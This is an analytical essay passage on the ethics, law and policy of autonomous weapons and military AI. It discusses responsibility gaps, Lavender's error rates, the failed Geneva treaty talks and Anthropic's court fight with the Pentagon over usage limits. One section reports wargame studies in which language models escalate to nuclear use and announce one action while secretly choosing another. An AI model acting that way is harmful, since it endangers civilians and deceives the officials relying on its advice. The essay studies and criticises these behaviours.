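Sparrow had already considered blaming the officer, but objected that this satisfies the victims only by unjustly punishing the officer for a choice he or she did not make. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. That removes much of the unfairness, since the person volunteered. But it only provides someone to punish and doesn't add any control, because a general who has accepted responsibility for every future attack need not know anything about a particular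 one.

Simpson and Müller make the stronger argument about blame, but it works only where someone has set a tolerance level, tested the weapon against it and told the commander the result. A commander who does not know how often a weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter cannot seriously take responsibility for that risk. The responsibility argument therefore supports testing and traceable decisions more strongly than a total ban.

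### Recognising the victim as a person

A highly accurate weapon with a named officer behind it would still trouble many people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a human being should take the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each life lost. A year earlier the philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that the law requires human judgment about whether a killing is justified, and that a machine applying rules does not exercise it. Leo's version is that moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". The common argument is roughly this:

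1. Taking a life is permissible only after a judgment that recognises the victim as a person.
2. A machine can match someone to a target profile but cannot recognise anyone as a person.
3. So a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim, even if a conscientious soldier would have fired at the same target.

The obvious objection is that missiles and landmines cannot recognise the people they kill either, and gunners have shelled map coordinates for more than a century without seeing who was there. If those deaths are compatible with human dignity, it is hard to see why deaths caused by autonomous weapons would not be.

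A good reply about the missile is that a person chose its target and could have refrained. Sparrow replies that mines are wrong partly for the same reason as autonomous weapons. When a mine explodes, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, and the user has shown that they do not care. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, though mainly because the mines maim civilians. Artillery is the hard case because gunners often decide to hit a place without deciding about the people in it.

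In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow still favoured a prohibition but conceded that the dignity argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, then whether using it shows disrespect depends on convention, as does what counts as an insult to the dead. Opponents of these weapons usually want a firmer basis than convention. But laws against desecrating corpses also rest on convention, and few people want to repeal them.

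If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, insisting on a human decision out of respect for the victims would mean accepting more civilian deaths. Dignity is a good reason to prefer human decisions when the results are about equal, but a much weaker one when the weapon would kill far fewer civilians.

### Force that costs the attacker little

Leo has another reason that does not depend on what a machine can recognise. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers may die. Autonomous weapons reduce that risk and put more distance between attackers and the people they kill. If governments fight more readily when their soldiers are safer and the killing is more distant, autonomous weapons will bring more wars, including wars that nobody should fight. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the US bishops' conference (USCCB),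 calls protecting soldiers a laudable goal but warns that taking people out of the fighting can create an illusion that war takes a smaller toll.

Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gave the best answer to this in an interview with the Norwegian Catholic site katolsk.no (2026). He agrees that technology can lower the threshold for using force, but says this is not necessarily bad where states ought to use force. He points out that no country wanted to risk its own personnel during the Rwandan genocide, so the threshold was too high. He asks what would have happened if someone had sent autonomous weapons instead.

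He is right about the motive, since Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers from Rwanda after Rwandan soldiers killed ten of them. But Rwanda is a poor example of where a weapon could have done the job, because it would have had to tell killers from victims, who were often neighbours who dressed alike and spoke the same language. A lower threshold also helps every government that has the weapons, whatever its cause, and governments usually think their own cause is good.

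Remotely piloted drones may lead to more confrontations, with fewer of them escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found similar restraint in wargames with national security professionals, who retaliated less when they lost a drone but were also more willing to send drones on risky missions. It is unclear whether this means more deaths, and the pattern may not hold for machines that choose their own targets.

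### Faster than anyone can check

Sparrow also doubted that armies would keep people in charge even if they promised to:

1. In some kinds of combat, above all in the air, the time available for a decision is falling below the time a person needs to make one.
2. A force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not wait.
3. So armies will let the weapons decide, and people will lose control of the killing.

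He added that the radio link between a weapon and its operator is an obvious target. Jamming in Ukraine has since given both sides a reason to build drones that can finish an attack after losing contact.

The usual answer is that people can control a weapon beforehand. Defensive guns on warships can already fire at incoming missiles faster than a crew could approve each shot, and few people object. The crew decides where, when and at what the guns may fire. Reichberg, who gives air defence as an example of AI used well, says control need not mean continuous human intervention.

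That is convincing for a ship's gun, which protects a small area against targets that seldom resemble civilians, while a crew stands by to switch it off. It is much less convincing when a weapon searches a city for fighters, who look like everyone else and may surrender after the operator has set the limits. The number of weapons matters as well as their speed, because a crew that can supervise one gun cannot supervise a thousand drones. The claim that whoever waits will lose is an argument from rivalry, and states make arms agreements partly so that they can wait safely.

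### The three requirements and the just war dispute

In paragraph 200 Leo responds to these worries with three requirements he calls non-negotiable, which Angelus News' *Pope Leo* (2026) summarises. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system led to a decision, so that a person remains accountable. People must not delegate lethal force to opaque or automated processes. States must agree on a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians, which diplomats in Geneva have been discussing. Leo adds in paragraph 199 that the chain of responsibility should include those who design and train a system as well as those who authorise and use it, and that speed should never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision.

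The reconstruction requirement answers the responsibility argument well and also applies to software that only advises. The shared framework addresses the problem of speed, since an army has little reason to slow down alone. The ban on delegation is the least clear of the three requirements. Reichberg supports them all and would presumably let a ship's crew set its gun in advance, but a stricter reader might object if the incoming aircraft had a pilot.

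Several of Leo's standards come from just war theory, the tradition of reasoning about when a state may fight and how. They include using force only as a last resort, keeping it proportionate and sparing non-combatants. It is puzzling, then, that he calls the theory "now outdated" in paragraph 192, though "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". Some commentators concluded that he had repudiated it. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* complains that the only authority he offers is a footnote citing *Fratelli Tutti*, Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical, and that Francis did not explain the point properly there either.

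Reichberg thinks only one idea is outdated, the "war of choice", which a state starts to settle a dispute or avenge a violated right. Many people accepted such wars in the nineteenth century, when no international body existed to settle disputes. Pius XII rejected the idea in 1944, the UN Charter followed in 1945, and John XXIII repeated the point in 1963, citing the destructive force of modern weapons. Reichberg recalls telling an archbishop that Ukrainians were waging a just defensive war. The archbishop replied, "That's not war, that's defense," disagreeing with him only about the word.

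The moral theologian Tobias Winright (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* He finds that the encyclical applies the criteria of last resort, proportionality and the protection of non-combatants. He also answers the complaint that governments abuse the theory with the Jesuit John Courtney Murray's reply that the Ten Commandments still hold when people break them. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* lists the philosopher Edward Feser among those who see the same criteria in the text.

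Their reading is the most plausible, because without those criteria Leo would have little basis for judging any weapon. About a week after the encyclical appeared, he told journalists that the theory came from centuries when nobody could imagine modern weapons. That sounds more sweeping than Reichberg's version, but it is close to John XXIII's reason. "Outdated" was still an unfortunate word for criteria that Leo goes on to use. The dispute matters less to secular readers, since the law of armed conflict already requires armies to spare civilians and limit incidental harm to them.

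### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers are frightened, exhausted and sometimes bent on revenge. He pointed to an official survey of American troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had better evidence, and it could record what the soldiers beside it did. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that violated a set of coded legal rules.

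Simpson and Müller take his position to be that armies may use such robots if fewer people die as a result. They think this is too permissive, and they borrow an example to show why. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 40. A policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but a million people now face five times the risk for the sake of everyone else.

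They therefore set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The risk to civilians on the other side must be lower than it would be from an all-human force, and it must be as low as the technology allows. Civilians could then accept the weapons in their own interest, even though the attacking army's soldiers would gain far more.

This is a better standard than Arkin's, but it assumes that the war would happen anyway. If robots halved the danger to civilians in each operation but led governments to launch three times as many, the total danger would rise by half. The standard also depends on what civilians could reasonably accept, so someone should ask them. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit philosophy student, wrote *The machines must not choose who dies* for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, from what he calls a Global South vantage point. He complains that others often discuss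 voices from the Global South but barely listen to them.

Whether machines can meet the standard is an empirical question, and the old examples are becoming outdated. An AI researcher writing for the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR, 2019) imagined a robot killing a child because she held out her ice cream to share. Image recognition no longer has serious trouble telling an ice cream from a gun. It is much harder to tell whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a guard or someone trying to surrender, or whether a target is worth the lives of the people nearby. Arkin's case is therefore strongest at sea or in an empty desert and weakest in towns, where most of the civilians are. To settle the question, armies would have to compare the civilian harm that soldiers and autonomous weapons cause in similar operations, and publish the results.

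Craig Albert defends military AI from a starting point much closer to Leo's. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) says he is torn between his faith and his work as a professor of intelligence and security studies. He shares Leo's concern for human dignity but argues that democratic societies must be prepared to use AI responsibly in war to protect it. He does not accept that just war theory is outdated, and he wants armies to keep developing AI "with much better, stronger guardrails".

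Albert's position is persuasive where AI is used for defense. A government that refused all military AI could leave its own cities less protected against missiles, and Reichberg adds that software that can find combatants could also find civilians and help armies avoid them. But the argument depends on guardrails holding under the pressure of war. Researchers have started to study part of that problem by testing language models in imaginary crises.

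### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic worry is that officials will ask a model to assess a crisis or list their options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early test from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues had five models act as the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

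In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal.

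Deadlines changed the models' behaviour a great deal. In games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and won none against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won 75%. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, always under a deadline. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war.

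Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The states were fictional, the games had winners, and some instructions told a model that its opportunity might not come again. No leader had to face voters or a general who refused an order. The games show that models can reason their way to nuclear use when the set-up rewards it, but not that they would recommend it to a real government.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country that the model advised and some of the wording, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional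 or nuclear force.

Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. No model chose actual use in as many as 2% of its answers. On average, the models chose a threat or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The inconsistency is harder to excuse. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of prompts drew both nuclear and non-nuclear choices from the same model. An official who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced different advice. Part of this inconsistency comes from the researchers' settings, which allowed the models' answers to vary. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either, because Gemini was the most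 consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

Payne's 95% counts games, while the benchmark's 2% counts single answers, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. Repetition alone could therefore explain much of the difference, and the pressure of the game could explain the rest. The same accumulation of risk can occur when a machine gives advice repeatedly over a long crisis.

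None of this shows that models are more warlike than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out much of what a diplomat might propose. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models picked it 19% of the time. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) did compare six models with human results, in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were close to people's at first but diverged in later rounds. Their explanations stressed stability and cooperation, almost the reverse of what Payne found. In an earlier wargame between the United States and China, however, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

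The set-up evidently matters as much as the model. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the exact rates are already dated. An army that wanted to rely on a model's advice would have to test each new version repeatedly, under deadlines and with the question asked in several ways.

### People who trust the machine

Bad advice does little harm if people recognise it as bad. But they may rely on a machine more than its performance deserves, a tendency called automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment that tested for this bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

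People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary adults at a screen, with no lives at stake, so the results may not carry over to trained officers. If they do, a short introductory course on AI could make an officer's judgment worse.

The most detailed public account of such a system in a recent war concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army approved its use after checking a sample by hand and finding the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds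 on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another had more trust in the system than in a soldier who had just lost a friend, a view very close to Arkin's argument.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The figures therefore depend on the officers' testimony.

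American officials have said more in public about their own software, though in less detail. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that tools from Project Maven had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked the targets. She also said software for recommending attack plans and weapons had often done worse than human planners. Public evidence about AI's role in the 2026 strikes on Iran is much weaker. The Patriot Post's *Can a Machine Fight a Just War?*, a partisan American commentary, repeats hearsay that AI helped to generate hundreds of strike coordinates within hours.

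Lavender and Maven are decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a person who formally decides. They are not autonomous weapons, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

### What a 10% error rate means

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, its list included 3,700 people who were not militants. Each of them became a possible target, along with anyone in the same house, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

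Even this calculation depends on what the 10% measures. Imagine a territory of a million people, 30,000 of them militants, and a system that finds 90% of the militants. An official could use "10% error" to mean either of two very different things:

| Meaning of "10% error" | Militants flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are not militants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the people on the list are not militants | 27,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
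| The system flags 10% of the people who are not militants | 27,000 | 97,000 | 78% |

Militants are rare in this population, so even a small rate of mistakes about everyone else puts many wrong names on the list. To keep the list 90% correct, the system could flag only about 3 in every 1,000 non-militants. A test on a small sample might not detect the difference between 3 and 6 in 1,000, but at the higher rate the list would contain nearly 6,000 people who should not be on it.

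Human review is supposed to catch these mistakes. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, it would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine working years. An army that adopts such a system for its speed will be reluctant to review names that slowly. A quick check that the target is a man also catches only the women on the list, and misses a policeman or a man who shares a militant's name.

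Human analysts make mistakes without software, and nobody has published an error rate for them that would allow a fair comparison. But a slow human process limits how many people those mistakes can endanger in a month.

Sparrow anticipated the problem in 2007 with the example of a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire but relies almost entirely on the computer's classification, so Sparrow doubted that the pilot could carry all the blame if the classification was wrong. The officer with 20 seconds is in a similar position. Human control requires a person who understands a decision, can stop it and answers for it. This officer can stop the attack and may have to answer for it, but has no time to understand why the system chose this man.

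To exercise control, a reviewer would need enough time, evidence from a source other than the system's own score, and freedom to refuse without damaging their career. Those conditions would be hard for outsiders to verify, but an inspector could ask how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. If a system is wrong about one person in ten and reviewers reject one recommendation in a thousand, they are approving nearly all of its errors and not exercising control.

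## What limits on military AI have governments and companies accepted?

No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict applies to them, as to every weapon, so an army may not aim one at civilians or use one that it cannot direct at a military target. But no international rule requires a person to approve each attack, or an officer to spend more than 20 seconds on each name on a target list. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. The specific limits that exist are a promise to keep negotiating, remarks after a summit, an internal Pentagon directive and the terms on which companies sell their models.

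### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Diplomats discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2019, six years into the talks, they agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not binding, and a government can accept this one without saying what the responsible person has to know or do.

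In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They made a joint appeal in August 2026, when that deadline had almost passed. In November the CCW's members met in Geneva for a Review Conference, where they could have opened formal negotiations.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states wanted a new law, arguing that autonomous weapons raise entirely new problems, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to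 a treaty* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

The United States and Russia have argued for years that the existing law of armed conflict is enough. American diplomats have added that more precise weapons could spare civilians, much as Arkin argues. Existing law defines which results armies must avoid, but it barely covers how much a commander must know about a machine's behaviour before deploying it. Supporters of a treaty want to fill that gap. The treaty's opponents also make many weapons, which gives them an interest in the outcome but doesn't make their argument wrong.

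An all-night session ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a treaty. The members instead gave themselves two years to develop rules and left open whether those rules will be binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Both accounts can be right, because both governments opposed a treaty and Russia seems to have defeated the last attempt to start work on one.

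The conference's decision has not yet created any rules to enforce, so every autonomous weapon that was lawful before the conference is still lawful. It commits governments to work on a text, which is more than most earlier rounds achieved. But they must also agree on that text by consensus, so any member can do in 2028 what Russia did in 2026. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the states that object, but it would not bind those states.

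### Forbidding some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to forbid some of them and set conditions on the rest. The Red Cross published an influential version of this proposal in 2021. It would forbid weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or explain, and weapons that target people. It would limit the other weapons' kinds of target, area and length of operation, and number of attacks. It would also keep them away from places with civilians and require a person who can supervise them and switch them off in time.

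Under this proposal, a ship's crew could keep an automatic gun that shoots down missiles. An army could send a drone to hunt tanks in an empty stretch of desert for an hour with an operator watching, but it could not send one to search a city for fighters, because the targets would be people.

Governments disagree about how much the first part should forbid. Some would ban only weapons that nobody could use without breaking the law of armed conflict. Since using such weapons is already illegal, that ban would add very little, and a treaty built on it would depend almost entirely on the conditions in its second part. The Red Cross version goes further because it bans machines that target people, even if they are accurate. Armies would have to give up more under that version, which helps explain why the large military powers prefer the narrower wording or no treaty at all.

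### The American and Chinese accounts

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

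The American and Chinese accounts are compatible but describe different promises. China's phrase is about AI in general, while Bessent's is about people being involved in military decisions, which is much less than controlling them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision. The US military could say it already meets this standard. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has said people make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in that conflict.

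Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written summary. That commitment was not binding either, but other governments could quote it. A later official in either country could deny that the leaders ever agreed to Bessent's version. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States announced after a summit in September 2026 may be more useful in practice. Rivals can warn each other about a stray drone without first agreeing on what human control means.

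Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a memo of 30 November sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The plan is consistent with what Bessent said, because a command can operate thousands of drones and still require people to approve their attacks. But the command would begin operating about a year before the Geneva experts' two years end. By then it would have bought equipment and trained crews, and its practices would be harder to change, as Collingridge would expect.

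### The Pentagon's own rule

The most detailed American limit is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

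The directive is closer to a licensing system for weapons that choose their own targets than to a ban on them, though people often read it as a ban. It requires an appropriate level of human judgment rather than control. American diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that this level varies with the weapon and its use, and that manual control is not always necessary. A commander who understands a weapon, picks an area for it and launches it may have exercised enough judgment, even if no person sees the target before the weapon explodes.

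This flexibility makes sense for a ship's gun, but it also means an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken the rule, since the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Nobody outside the government can sue over a violation, and a Secretary of Defense can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

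The Pentagon does not appear to have repealed or replaced the 2023 version, so it is probably still in force, but the policy around it has changed. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who also uses the title Secretary of War, issued a memorandum on AI with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

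### The uses that Anthropic refused

Companies that sell AI have also set limits, and have sometimes withdrawn them. After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses a year earlier. A company can change these policies whenever it likes. A contract is stronger, because neither side can change the terms alone and either can sue if the other breaks them.

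Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon restricted the use of Claude, its language model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, their terms were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

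That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy more records about millions of people than its staff could ever read, but a model could read them all.

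This dispute over "lawful" use is linked to the one in Geneva because no treaty or American statute forbade autonomous weapons. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore have allowed the Pentagon to use it in such weapons, subject to a directive that the Pentagon itself can change.

### The government's measures and its reasons

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel firms to supply what national security requires. Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to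 it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated the company a risk under two laws, and his department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

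The government's reasons come mostly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He said the company had demanded an approval role in military decisions and had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports identifying this as the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

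The evidence does not support the fear that Anthropic could interfere during a military operation. The government did not dispute that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. The government's lawyers later argued instead that the company might train a future version to refuse certain tasks. That is possible, since training shapes what a model will do. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before they use it, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other company's "black box" model.

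Michael's complaint about an approval role is more serious, because no commander should have to call a supplier during an attack. He traced it to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The Venezuela episode is weaker evidence for his complaint, because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

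### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal court of appeals. A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists (2026) filed a brief there supporting the company, two months before the encyclical appeared. Lin suspended the measures in her case on 26 March. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same in April, when the country was at war. It contrasted the risk to national security with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

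The final rulings came a month apart, on 27 August and 25 September:

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, by 2 votes to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | An older procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, even with good motives |
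| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of a prior hearing | Unlawful | Lawful, or at most a harmless error |
| Outcome | Designation struck down, along with the wider bans | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

Some of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued similarly in dissent, noting that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". She concluded that the law was not about a contractor who openly enforces the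 limits in its contract.

The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile, because both courts were looking at the same events. Hegseth set a deadline for accepting the clause and acted when it passed, which fits the majority's view well. That view explains why he stopped buying from Anthropic, but not why he tried to stop a military contractor from using Claude in its civilian work, or why Michael wrote to Amodei the day after the formal designation that "we are very close here" on a contract. Those facts better fit Lin's view that the government wanted to make an example of the company. Anthropic's refusal probably led to the break, and the public quarrel probably made the penalty much larger.

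The judges in the majority also worried that nobody can fully predict what Claude will do. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas mentions the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Unpredictability is a reason not to depend on a model in combat, but it is just as good a reason for Anthropic's position that the model should not choose whom to kill.

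For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling against the wider bans remains in effect. CCIA, a trade association for the computer and communications industry, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeal ruling leaves contractors unsure where the boundary lies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

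### Whether a supplier may set limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the Trump administration, filed the only brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. In its response to Lin's ruling, AFPI accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

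Paragraph 110 of the encyclical supports this argument. If technical power does not automatically confer the right to govern, then skill at building models does not give Amodei the right to decide how the United States fights. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier with different politics had a contract that forbade the army to use its software to defend a particular ally.

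But refusing to take part in something is different from governing it. Pfizer announced in 2016 that it would stop its drugs from reaching execution chambers, although elected state governments wanted them and the executions were lawful. The states had to look for other drugs or methods, but they kept control of criminal justice. Leo also wants the chain of responsibility for a weapon to include the people who design and train it. It would be unfair to hold engineers responsible for a use they had no right to refuse. They may also know better than the customer how their product fails.

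How far the democratic objection applies depends on what kind of limit the supplier sets. A limit stated before the sale is a refusal, because the customer can reject it and buy elsewhere. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers to choose from. A company that decides during a war which operations may go ahead shares in command, and the objection then applies in full. Anthropic's two fixed limits were refusals, but its reported offer to consider exceptions by telephone came much closer to sharing in command, even if the company meant it as a concession.

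The same reasoning limits how the government may respond to a company's refusal. It may stop buying from the company, as Lin said repeatedly, but threatening the company's business with everyone else punishes it for refusing. In a dissent quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Henderson saw only "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" in Anthropic's conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

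### What a contract cannot do

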